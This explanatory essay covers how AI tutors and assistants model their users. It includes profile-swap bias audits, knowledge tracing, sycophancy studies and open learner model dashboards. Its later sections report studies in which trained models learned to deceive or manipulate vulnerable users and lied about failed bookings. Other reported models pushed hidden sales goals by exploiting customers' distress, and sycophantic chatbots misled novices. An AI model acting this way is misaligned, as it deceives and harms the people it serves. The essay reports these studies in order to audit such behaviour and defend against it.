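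That is a reasonable description of these two models, but the effects are small, with most of the reported averages below 0.3. The averages also ignore which group each difference favoured, so even a perfectly fair tutor would score above zero. GPT-5-mini was tested on 150 pairs of conversations in physics, and with that many pairs, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.08, or more if many pairs tied. The researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect is 0.10. The largest results, such as 0.28 for first language with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in physics, are harder to dismiss, but nobody has checked them with real students.

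Written feedback shows the loss of depth more clearly. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders, changing only a sentence about the student. When the student was described as learning English, the models concentrated on spelling and grammar and wrote less about argument and evidence. Students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. Tan and colleagues compare this with research on teachers who hold back criticism from minority students for fear of seeming racist.

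To measure the shifts, the researchers listed the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each label and counted how often they appeared. For English learners, these words rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the words counted. For girls, the increase was only 0.6 percentage points. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers picked the words from the same feedback. Names that merely suggested a student's race or gender had weaker and less consistent effects. The newest of the four models was Llama 3.3, from 2024.

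A student can get correct comments on spelling and never learn that their argument has no evidence. Checking whether the comments are correct would miss this problem, and so would counting refusals. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice under eight identities. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged more with younger men. The test used only 30 questions, and more hedging doesn't necessarily make advice worse.

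### How a low estimate can confirm itself

The simplest explanation for these results is that models treat signs of social status as signs of ability. Poverty and poor schooling often appear together in the text that models learn from, and describing a student's background in a prompt can lead the model to use it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two further causes, though they tested neither. Human raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that match their mistaken beliefs, and training a model not to mislead people may teach it to withhold answers from those who seem unlikely to understand them.

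A student's social status can outweigh much better evidence of their ability. The Indian Institutes of Technology admit students through a highly competitive exam, so a place at one is strong evidence of ability in mathematics and physics. Gupta and colleagues found that poorer students from disadvantaged castes at these institutes still got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than their privileged classmates did.

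A low estimate can also become true. Suppose two equally able students ask about the circuit, and only one gets an explanation that reaches the phase angle. The assistant then sets both a similar problem. The student who never saw the last step is more likely to fail, which would lower the assistant's estimate of them. The lower estimate would be accurate, because that student now knows less, so checking estimates against test results would not reveal the unequal treatment.

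The same can happen without a test. A user who gets a basic answer has only basic terms for the next question, and the assistant may take that question as further evidence that the user is a beginner. These audits looked at single exchanges or short tutoring sessions, so nobody knows how quickly such a gap would grow. One precaution is to occasionally offer users something harder than their estimated level, so they have a chance to prove the estimate wrong.

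### Slow and fast learners in knowledge tracing

A tutor can treat people unequally even if it knows nothing about their background. When Corbett and Anderson introduced knowledge tracing in 1994, they noticed that their model underestimated above-average students, who got more practice than they needed. It also overestimated below-average students, who got too little practice and did worse on the test than the model had predicted.

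Doroudi and Brunskill reproduced the problem with simulated students. At each practice, slow learners had a 5% chance of learning a skill and fast learners a 30% chance. A Bayesian model fitted to a mixture of the two gave an estimated learning probability of about 10%, so after every attempt it credited slow learners with about twice as much learning as they had done. The table shows how many students each rule passed before they had learned the skill, and how much unnecessary practice it gave the others.

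| When practice stops | Slow learners passed too early | Fast learners passed too early | Extra practices, slow | Extra practices, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Bayesian model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Separate models for slow and fast learners | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

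Even the single Bayesian model is much fairer than giving everyone the same amount of practice. A fixed amount would have to include about 46 unnecessary practices per student to make the gap between slow and fast learners as small. Requiring five correct answers in a row nearly removes the gap but doubles the wasted work. Doroudi and Brunskill accept the extra work because they define fairness as everyone reaching the same knowledge, however long it takes, though students who have to do the extra exercises might disagree.

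Separate models for slow and fast learners help only if students learn the way the Bayesian method assumes. The researchers also simulated students who improved gradually instead of learning each skill all at once. When the tutor counted a skill as mastered, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next question right and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting a separate model to each group left the gap at 11 points. A method that estimated each student's own rate of improvement brought both groups above 95%.

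Knowledge tracing passes slow learners too early, whereas the language models in the audits underestimated people with low status. An assistant could make both errors. It could underestimate someone at first because of their background, then raise its estimate too fast because it assumes everyone learns at the average rate.

### The swapped-profile audit

A developer can look for these problems by asking an assistant the same question under different profiles and comparing the answers in pairs:

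1. Choose questions with answers that someone can check, including some about health, money and law. For open questions, list the facts that every answer must contain.
2. Write profiles that differ in one respect, such as income, schooling or the assistant's own label of "beginner". Add a control profile of the same length with neutral details, because any extra text can affect a model, as it did with Llama 3.
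3. Present each profile in several ways, such as a stored memory, a remark in the message and an earlier conversation.
4. Ask every question under every profile, and ask it twice under the control profile to see how much answers vary by chance.
5. Mark correctness without showing the marker the profile. Record refusals, missing facts and reading level separately.
6. Compare the results question by question, and read the answers that changed.

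The third step is necessary because results depend on how the model learns who the user is. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six ways of signalling a user's age, gender or race to seven models. Explicit statements produced larger differences between groups than subtler signals, and changing the signal could change which groups seemed to be treated differently. Real conversation histories are closest to ordinary use, so an audit that relies only on statements like "I am a low-income student" will probably exaggerate the problem. Such an audit can also miss a problem. In EduFair-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B seemed the fairest tutor when prompts described students directly, but it had some of the largest gaps when prompts gave only their names.

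Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, swapped gendered words in student essays and looked at how much the feedback changed. They compared this with how much it changed when they submitted unchanged essays a second time, because ordinary randomness can otherwise look like bias.

Suppose an audit asks 1,000 questions under a control profile and again under a profile that describes someone who left school early. The results might look like this:

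| | Right for the early leaver | Wrong for the early leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the control | 850 | 70 |
| Wrong for the control | 30 | 50 |

The assistant gets 920 questions right for the control and 880 for the early leaver, a gap of 4 percentage points. The 900 questions with the same result under both profiles provide no evidence about which profile does better. If the profile made no difference, the other 100 should split roughly evenly. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, measures how far they depart from an even split:

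(70 − 30)² ÷ (70 + 30) = 16

Chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in 10,000 audits. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 2 to 6 points.

The 100 changed answers aren't evidence of bias by themselves, because asking the questions twice under the control profile might also change 100 answers. In that case, though, about 50 should change from right to wrong and about 50 from wrong to right. The developer should also read the 70 questions that the assistant answered correctly only under the control profile. If it refused to answer 40 of them under the other profile, the problem may lie in a safety filter, and better explanations won't fix it.

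Detecting smaller gaps takes much larger audits. If 10% of answers change between profiles, a developer needs about 8,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one point, the size that Reusens and colleagues found for GPT-4o. A company that tests 200 questions and finds no significant difference has learned very little. It would do better to decide in advance what gap it will tolerate, then keep testing until the whole confidence interval is below that limit.

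### The objection that novices need different answers

Giving everyone the same answer can also be unfair. A reply written for an engineer may be useless to a beginner, who can't absorb that much at once. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that simpler wording may help students with limited English. If developers respond to these audits by making assistants ignore ability, novices will probably be hurt most.

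This is a good argument against requiring identical text, which the audit doesn't do. The beginner's answer can have shorter sentences, a worked example and fewer ideas at a time, as long as it is equally correct and includes everything the reader needs to act on it. A reasonable test for depth is whether the person can easily get the rest. An assistant that explains the first half of the circuit problem and offers to continue has adapted its explanation, but one that stops at the definitions and treats the question as answered has given a worse answer.

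The objection is harder to answer when background is a clue to what a student knows. Suppose 40% of students from poorer families have studied complex numbers, which would help with the circuit problem, compared with 60% of richer students. An assistant that treats every poorer student as unprepared and every richer student as prepared will be wrong about 40% of each group. Unprepared richer students will get too much but can ask for something simpler, whereas prepared poorer students will get too little and may never find out that there was more to ask for.

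The assistant can ask whether the student has used complex numbers, or look at an attempt at the problem, instead of guessing from income. Either is much better evidence about that student. If neither is available, the assistant can give the full solution and briefly explain each unfamiliar term.

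## Preventing a user profile from making answers less truthful

A Cognitive Tutor marks every student's answers by the same rules. A wrong entry turns red whether the tutor's estimate of the student's skill is 0.05 or 0.98. The estimate affects which problem comes next, but it can't change which answers count as correct.

A general assistant has no such separation. The model receives a stored profile together with the question, so the profile can affect the facts in the reply as easily as the tone. Developers also train assistants partly on people's ratings, and people may rate an answer higher because it agrees with them. This can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Unlike the lower accuracy that some models showed for disadvantaged profiles, sycophancy can harm any user, including an expert whose mistake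 the assistant doesn't correct.

### Yielding to authority

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily seven models abandoned their answers to multiple-choice questions in medicine, economics and business. The researchers first asked each model every question 50 or 100 times to see how much its answers varied. Then, after the model had chosen one of four options, they suggested a fifth, which was always wrong, and asked the model to keep its answer or switch.

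Models switched answers more often when they were uncertain. On the economics questions, they switched 10% of the time if they had given the same answer in every earlier run, and 38% of the time if their answers had varied. For medical diagnosis, the figures were 29% and 40%. Guo and colleagues call switching from a perfectly consistent answer "pure sycophancy". That seems too strong, because the standard wording only asked the model to consider another option, without saying that anyone believed it.

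They also tried two more forceful wordings, one saying that the user believed the new answer and the other saying that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had suggested it. Models were generally most likely to switch answers when the suggestion came from these authorities, though the pattern differed between models.

The paper describes this as the effect of the user's perceived expertise, but the physician and the economists are third parties. There is weaker evidence that users' own claims of expertise matter. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) discusses an earlier study in which such claims changed sycophancy by at most 4.4%. It suggests that models may discount a claim anyone can make, and that the study often gave people expertise in the wrong field. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites another finding that a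 user's opinion can override a model's knowledge, whatever expertise the user claims. The label "expert" in a profile may therefore add less pressure than the user's opinion.

### Profiles and memory

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations to test the effect of memory. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, giving them a student's conversations, a short memory profile drawn from those conversations, or neither. A language model judged whether each reply found any fault with the person asking.

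Memory profiles raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. They did not significantly change Llama 4 Scout's agreement, but full conversations raised it by 25%. Neither significantly changed GPT 5.1's agreement. Invented conversations with no real user also raised Llama's agreement by 15%, so personal information can't explain all of the effect.

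Personal dilemmas have no answer key, so these results are better evidence about flattery than about factual accuracy. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) included 100 questions that contained a factual error related to the user's interests, and scored how well each model resisted the error, out of 100. GPT-4o mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with four memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. The memory systems often retrieved memories that were irrelevant to the question. Reranking, filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly and often made the useful personalisation worse.

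Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages containing doubtful claims, each suited to an invented person, and sent them to 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase with the matching profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

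The profile's position also mattered. When a long run of unrelated mathematics, science and coding questions separated the profile from the message, the increase over having no profile was only 2.4 points. Developers who put a user's profile right next to every new question may therefore be putting it in the worst place.

Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% of messages from people who seemed most open to it.

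### Where the agreement comes from

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support in three large collections of human ratings for the common explanation that models learn flattery from raters who prefer it. In the collection with the biggest difference, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 36% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 25%. In the collection with the smallest difference, the figures were 16% and 14%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

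There were exceptions. For false moral or interpersonal claims, raters in one collection favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points, while raters in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The researchers also didn't train a model on these ratings, so training could still turn a small preference into a large one.

Automated grading may be another source of inappropriate agreement with users. Developers often have one language model grade another's replies during training, using written criteria. When the researchers had a model write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on criteria for 20 such values and, separately, on criteria for their opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% for the values and 36.9% for their opposites, and it was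 higher for each of the 20 values than for its opposite. But the researchers had chosen values likely to produce this effect, and 20 values picked at random gave mixed results.

### How agreement misled novices

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two prediction programs, each with four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a more corrective chatbot for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes for each.

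Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same list of the student's apparent misconceptions, compiled by another model that had access to the solutions. The only difference was that one chatbot had instructions to be sycophantic. If a student blamed the wrong part of the program, that chatbot tended to agree and help with an irrelevant fix.

The researchers scored the repaired programs so that 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the performance of a fully repaired version. Students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Results varied widely between students, but the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). In quizzes before and after the task, students' mistaken beliefs improved significantly only with the corrective chatbot. One student who followed the sycophantic chatbot into a long, useless repair explained, "when I don't know, I just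 follow the chatbot".

Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve of them saw no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed only things like tone or formatting. On average, students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. They did rate the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, so they had some sense of what the other one lacked.

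The 44-point gap probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary sycophancy, because one chatbot was designed to be sycophantic and the other had better information about the student's mistakes than most assistants would. The study also included no experts, so it can't show that sycophancy harms novices more than experts, though an expert would presumably catch more of the bad advice.

In early trials, the chatbots behaved much alike when students only asked what was wrong with the code, so the researchers encouraged students to state their own theory of the problem. This suggests that novices could take the easy precaution of asking for the assistant's diagnosis before offering their own.

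### Learning whom to mislead

In the worst case, training teaches a model to recognise the users it can please by harming them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B to earn more approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2% of them, who were gullible or overdependent, approved of replies that encouraged the harmful choice. The model learned to encourage that choice in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

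The model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language did not change after training. Adding ordinary safety training did little to prevent the behaviour. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in another it made the problem harder to see. A travel assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying and began talking users out of booking.

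Simulated users and a small model can show only that this is possible. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, a November 2026 follow-up by Jiang, Li and colleagues, looked for similar behaviour in 15 newer models without extra training. The researchers gave each model a hidden sales goal that conflicted with its usual advice. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to choose the voucher.

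Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to do so. Jiang and colleagues also compared customers who said they didn't really understand how these things work with otherwise identical customers who said they did. The hidden goal made the nine open-source models exploit a professed lack of understanding 3.4 percentage points less than a claim to understand. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so developers can evidently prevent most of this behavior.

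### Having a model state its assumptions

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suggest that much flattery comes from wrong assumptions about what the user wants. They had models score nine possible assumptions about a user from 0 to 1, including that the user wants validation, is right, and knows more about the situation than the model does.

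A stated score could be a plausible invention with no influence on the reply. The researchers therefore looked inside two Llama models for patterns that matched the scores. While a model reads a message, it computes long lists of numbers. For each assumption, they fitted a formula, called a linear probe, that predicts the score from those numbers. The probe also gives a direction in which the numbers move as the score rises, so researchers can strengthen or weaken the assumption as the model writes:

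new internal state = old internal state + strength × direction

An adjustment with a negative strength weakens an assumption about the user. Strengthening the assumption that a user wanted validation or emotional support generally made replies more flattering, while strengthening the assumption that they wanted information or practical help made replies less flattering. Small and moderate adjustments barely affected the replies' general quality.

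The method had much weaker effects on factual errors. However, one assumption it could change, that the user knew more, is close to a competence estimate, and strengthening it made the larger Llama model less accurate on factual questions. Strengthening the assumption that a user wanted objectivity made replies vaguer, the reverse of what the researchers expected.

Just asking a model to state its assumptions before answering could increase flattery, so stated assumptions are more useful for finding a problem than as a standard part of the prompt. They can also be wrong about the user. When people judged messages that implicitly sought reassurance, 94% of their answers said the writer wanted comfort or validation if the message was to another person, compared with 58% when they imagined sending the same messages to an AI system.

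### Keeping the profile out of the facts

A sensible design rule is to let the user model change how an assistant presents an answer, but not which facts it asserts. Suppose a nurse asks whether antibiotics will shorten her cold, and her profile records that she believes they will. The assistant should still tell her they won't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. It can use medical terms without defining them because she is a nurse, and it has good reason to address her mistaken belief directly.

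The rule applies to what the profile records about her ability, opinions and wish for reassurance, but not to facts that change what the right answer is. If she later develops a bacterial infection, for example, a recorded penicillin allergy should affect which drug the assistant mentions, as it should for anyone with that allergy.

To keep a user profile from making its answers less truthful, an assistant could respond in two steps. It would first work out the answer from the question and any relevant circumstances, without access to the rest of the profile. It would then use the profile to choose the wording and examples, and finally compare the claims in the two versions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest restricting profiles, or leaving them out, when a task calls for factual correction. But none of these studies tested the two-step method, which would make replies slower.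 The method also wouldn't remove an opinion the user includes in the question, so that opinion could still influence the answer.

### When an expert disagrees

The strict rule seems to ignore useful evidence. If a pharmacist says an assistant is wrong about a drug, the assistant should take that more seriously than the same remark from someone who has never studied pharmacy.

By Bayes' theorem, an objection should lower the assistant's confidence more when it comes from a group whose objections better distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of its answer, and pharmacists object to 60% of wrong answers but only 5% of right ones. A pharmacist's objection is then 12 times as likely if the answer is wrong. The odds that the answer is right fall from 9:1 to 9:12, so the assistant should now be only 43% sure. If laypeople object to 30% of wrong answers and 20%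 of right ones, a layperson's objection should lower its confidence only to 86%.

This argument depends on knowing who the user is. If the assistant has only inferred a 40% chance that the user is a pharmacist, the objection should leave it 75% sure of its original answer. Assistants are poor at inferring expertise from conversation, so inferred expertise should rarely be enough to reverse an answer.

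A user's profession alone is not evidence about a drug, so an assistant has no reason to change its answer just because the user is a pharmacist. If she objects to the answer, her objection is evidence. When she supports it with a reason the assistant can check, the assistant should judge the reason itself, and give it the same weight if a patient pastes it in. If her evidence is something the assistant can't see, such as a patient's reaction to the drug, it can reasonably update on her word, but it should say that it is relying on her account.

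Guo and colleagues propose that tools for physicians should be open to correction while tools for patients should hold firm, since patients usually lack medical expertise. That is reasonable for general medical facts, but patients often know more than anyone else about their own symptoms and what they have taken.

Making an assistant resist pressure can also make it ignore good corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested models with suggested answers, half of which corrected the model's own mistakes. Claude Opus 5 looked far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting 21% of suggestions from users while Sonnet adopted 78%. But Opus also adopted only 27% of suggestions from supposedly reliable sources, such as an expert or a textbook, while Sonnet adopted 98%. Instructing models to be less sycophantic made them adopt fewer suggestions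 from both users and reliable sources.

In another of their experiments, models followed a user's false claim about as often when only a private grader would see the reply as when the user would see it. The models seem to give the claim too much weight as evidence, rather than trying to please the user. Training for approval could still have caused this tendency.

### Testing for both mistakes

A test of the design rule therefore has to measure how often an assistant gives up right answers and how often it rejects good corrections. A developer can adapt the swapped-profile audit by adding questions that the assistant gets wrong and comparing its answers with no profile to its answers with profiles that describe the user as a beginner or an expert in the subject. The profile should come directly before the question, where it had the largest effect in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

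When the assistant is right, the user objects without giving a reason. When it is wrong, the user gives a sound reason that the assistant can check. The objections should have the same wording under every profile. The results might look like this:

| Profile | Gives up a right answer | Accepts a sound correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 85% |
| Beginner | 8% | 60% |
| Expert | 25% | 86% |

This assistant dismisses sound reasons when they come from a beginner and gives in to experts who offer no reason. An expert's objection is some evidence even without a reason, so the test should use questions that the assistant answers correctly every time. If it is 99% sure of an answer, even the pharmacist's objection should leave it 89% sure, so it should not switch.

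The developer should also test profiles that suggest a user is gullible or dependent on the assistant, and report those results separately. If 2% of users are susceptible and the assistant misleads them in 80% of conversations, the overall rate of misleading conversations is only 1.6%, which is easy to dismiss as ordinary error.

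## Letting people see, correct and limit what is inferred about them

Developers can use audits to measure how often profiles distort an assistant's answers, but audits don't help a particular person whose profile is wrong. That person needs to be able to see and change the profile. Tutoring researchers have experimented with this since the 1990s. They call a student model that students can look at an open learner model.

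### Skill bars in the classroom

The skill meter in a Cognitive Tutor, whose bars turn gold at mastery, is the simplest kind of open learner model. SQL-Tutor, which teaches a language for querying databases, checks work against hundreds of rules but displays only six bars, each showing how much the student has got right, got wrong and not yet covered. Bull and Kay (2013), in *Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes*, list reasons for showing students this information. It lets them correct errors in the model, plan their study and think about what they know, and it respects their right to see what a system stores about them.

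Students do look at the bars, but not always for those reasons. For *Students' Understanding of Their Student Model* (2011), Long and Aleven surveyed 47 American high school students who had used Cognitive Tutors for at least three years. Twenty-eight said they checked the bars after every problem. Their teacher thought they were "just concerned with getting their bars yellow" and rarely reflected on what the bars meant.

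Thirty of the 47 students said they sometimes disagreed with the bars. For 35 students, the researchers picked one skill that the tutor rated above 0.6 and one that it rated below 0.4, and asked the students to rate themselves on both from 1 to 7. On average, they gave themselves 5.0 for the strong skill and 5.2 for the weak one. Long and Aleven assume the tutor's estimates are accurate, so they suspect the students assessed themselves poorly. But the students may not have known what they were rating. They filled in the survey away from the tutor, only about a quarter gave an example of a problem that used either skill, and even the teacher found some of the skill names confusing.

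Students also misunderstood how the bars moved. Three of the five whom Long and Aleven interviewed wrongly believed that a bar kept falling with every further hint. A student who believes this has a reason to stop reading hints just when they become specific enough to help.

### Do visible estimates improve learning?

Long and Aleven (2013), in *Supporting Students’ Self-Regulated Learning with an Open Learner Model*, had students assess their own skills before seeing the tutor's estimates. They randomly assigned 62 seventh-graders to versions of a tutor for linear equations, which the students used for five lessons. In the versions with the new display, students finished a problem, rated how well they could solve equations of that level and picked their weakest skill. The bars showing the tutor's estimates appeared and moved only after these steps. The other students saw no bars and weren't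 asked to assess themselves. Half the versions also let students choose the level of their next problem, which made no clear difference to test scores.

The 56 students who finished took a test that included equations and true-or-false questions about concepts. The table gives simple averages of the groups with and without the display.

| | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Equations, before | 50% | 42% |
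| Equations, after | 70% | 63% |
| Concepts, before | 48% | 41% |
| Concepts, after | 53% | 41% |

Students with the display scored significantly higher on the final test as a whole (p = 0.03) and on the conceptual questions, but not on the equations. That comparison used only final scores, and the students with the display had started ahead. Their lead on equations stayed at about seven points. Their lead on concepts grew from six points to twelve, but neither group's concept score was much above the 50% or so expected from random guessing on true-or-false questions.

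Long and Aleven (2017), in *Enhancing learning outcomes through self-regulated learning support with an Open Learner Model*, added a second, larger experiment, bringing the total to 302 students. The overall benefit did not recur. Students with the display learned more only if they also shared control over which problem came next. This makes some sense, because an estimate is more useful to students who can act on it. *Evaluating the Effect of Open Student Models on Self-Assessment* reports benefits from simple skill meters in two other tutors, so these displays can help, but not reliably.

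### Arguing with the estimate

A student who disagrees with a skill bar can't change it. Some open learner models let students edit the estimate directly, and others let them negotiate it. In *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, Kerly and Bull (2008) tested negotiation with 25 British children aged 10 and 11. The system asked questions on six science topics and recorded both its own estimate of the child's knowledge and the child's stated confidence for each topic. All the children could see both records, and about half could also discuss any difference with a chatbot.

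In one exchange, the chatbot tells a child that it rates her knowledge of evaporation as low because she got three of four questions wrong. She asks for more questions and gets two right, so the chatbot raises its estimate to "good". She then raises her own confidence rating to match. Discussion of this kind reduced the total gap between the chatbot's estimates and the children's own ratings by 1.35 points on average, compared with 0.45 for children who could only view the estimates. The children who discussed the estimates also answered fewer questions, 35 compared with 51, so extra practice doesn't explain the difference.

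Kerly and Bull call this an improvement in self-assessment, but they measured it as agreement with the system. A persuasive chatbot that talked children out of correct beliefs would have scored equally well on that measure. The exchange about evaporation avoids this problem because new answers settle the dispute.

People will also dispute correct estimates. In a course with a mastery rule, a student who can set their own skill bar to 0.95 can skip the practice, so the tutor can reasonably require a few more answers before accepting the change. An adult who tells an assistant to stop explaining percentages affects nobody else and shouldn't have to pass a quiz. The assistant can follow the instruction and keep its evidence separately, as Kerly and Bull's system did.

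An estimate of what someone knows is easiest to edit when it is written in ordinary text. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) describes a system in which one model writes a summary of what a student knows and a second model uses it. A teacher can correct the summary before the second model receives it.

### A dashboard for a chatbot

A chatbot may adapt to a guess about its user that nobody has written down. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that tries to display such guesses. The prototype works with Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta, and covers the user's age, gender, education and economic status.

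The researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a known attribute, such as a college education. They added the unfinished sentence "I think the education level of this user is" to the end of a conversation and recorded the 5,120 numbers that each layer of the network computed at that point. They then trained linear probes, the kind of formula Cheng and colleagues used to study flattery, to estimate from these numbers the probability that the user had, say, a college education. They tested the probes on the 20% of conversations they had held back from training.

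To change a guess about a user, the researchers trained a second set of probes. They then shifted the network's internal numbers in the direction these probes gave, as in the flattery experiments. They tested this on 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 then compared answers written under opposite settings, such as high and low economic status, and had to match each answer to its setting.

| Attribute | Probe accuracy | GPT-4 matched the altered answers correctly |
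|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 100% |
| Economic status | 97% | 97% |

Chen and colleagues chose questions whose answers might depend on the attribute, so the last column doesn't show how often ordinary answers would change. Some of the changes were still alarming. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot at first mentioned both direct and connecting flights, but with economic status set to low, it said there were no direct flights.

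The dashboard sits next to the conversation and shows the most likely guess for each user attribute, with a confidence percentage. Users can pin a guess at 0% or 100% and have the chatbot answer again.

Nineteen people tried the chatbot while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six exchanges, its guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, the guesses were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%). One participant had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his economic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

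Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's guesses about them (6.1 out of 7) and to control them (6.0), although five found the guesses uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Nearly all were students or researchers, so their enthusiasm may not be typical. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to how well it had guessed who they were, which is worrying because a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give them poor advice about exercise.

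Displaying a guess was often useful even when the guess was wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed him that the chatbot had inferred he was a woman.

### What the probes establish

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used the same data to test how well a program could guess the attributes without access to the network. A simple classifier that counted short sequences in the text of the conversations was 92% to 98% accurate, about as accurate as the probes. The invented users had been written to reveal who they were, so their attributes were more or less explicit in the text. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither prove nor rule out that the model represents its users internally.

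The altered answers are better evidence, because they show that shifting the network's internal values along these directions changes what the model tells people. But they don't show how much the model relies on those directions when nobody interferes. A display based on such probes therefore needs a check that changing a displayed guess changes the answer as expected.

The dashboard is also a poor guide to competence because its education setting has just three levels, the highest being "college and beyond". Displaying competence requires a separate entry for each subject.

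*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a more detailed successor called Latent Mirror. It would show users an inference, such as a chronic illness, alongside the passages that led to it, such as a single mention of a symptom. Users could then suppress the inference inside the network. The proposal has not been tested with users, but showing the evidence is clearly better than showing a percentage, because people can judge whether a passing remark supports the conclusion.

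### What memory settings reveal

For most people, the nearest equivalent to a dashboard is their assistant's memory page. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have memory features, but the best evidence about what they store concerns ChatGPT, whose users can review, change and delete saved entries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from people who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", which would miss less direct requests, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar 95% among 7,051 memory updates.

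OpenAI's help pages tell users that they control what ChatGPT remembers, but also that it may save useful details unprompted, so control mostly means deleting things afterwards. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, such as health details, unless asked. Dash and colleagues found health information in ChatGPT's memories of 35% of participants.

About half of the entries described something psychological, such as what the person knew, believed or wanted. A memory page can therefore show a competence estimate that the assistant has saved as a sentence, such as "is new to Python", but not one that the model forms from the wording of the current message and never saves. Deleting the saved sentence doesn't stop the model from drawing the same conclusion again.

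The answer may also not reveal the assistant's estimate of the user. Park and colleagues told their model to write for a given level of expertise and never to mention it, so that participants could rate the answers without bias. That was sensible in an experiment, but one line of instructions could make a commercial assistant do the same. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people learned only after a month of conversations that their chatbot had been keeping psychological profiles of them. Asking the assistant what it assumes can help, but its reply may not match what shaped the answer.

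### Use by employers, schools and insurers

An estimate of a user's knowledge that improves explanations can do a lot of damage when it is used for other purposes. Suppose a payroll clerk asks her company's assistant thirty questions about a new tax rule because she wants to get it right, while a colleague guesses. If their employer ranked staff by the assistant's estimates, it could easily conclude that she was the weaker of the two. Once employees suspected this, they would stop asking questions, and the company would make more payroll errors.

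A school could put a pupil in a lower set because of the hints he used at home. An insurer could treat a change in someone's writing as a sign of memory loss, or steer customers who seem confused towards worse cover. These examples are hypothetical, but Chen and colleagues point out that attributes like those on their dashboard already influence admissions, hiring, loans and insurance.

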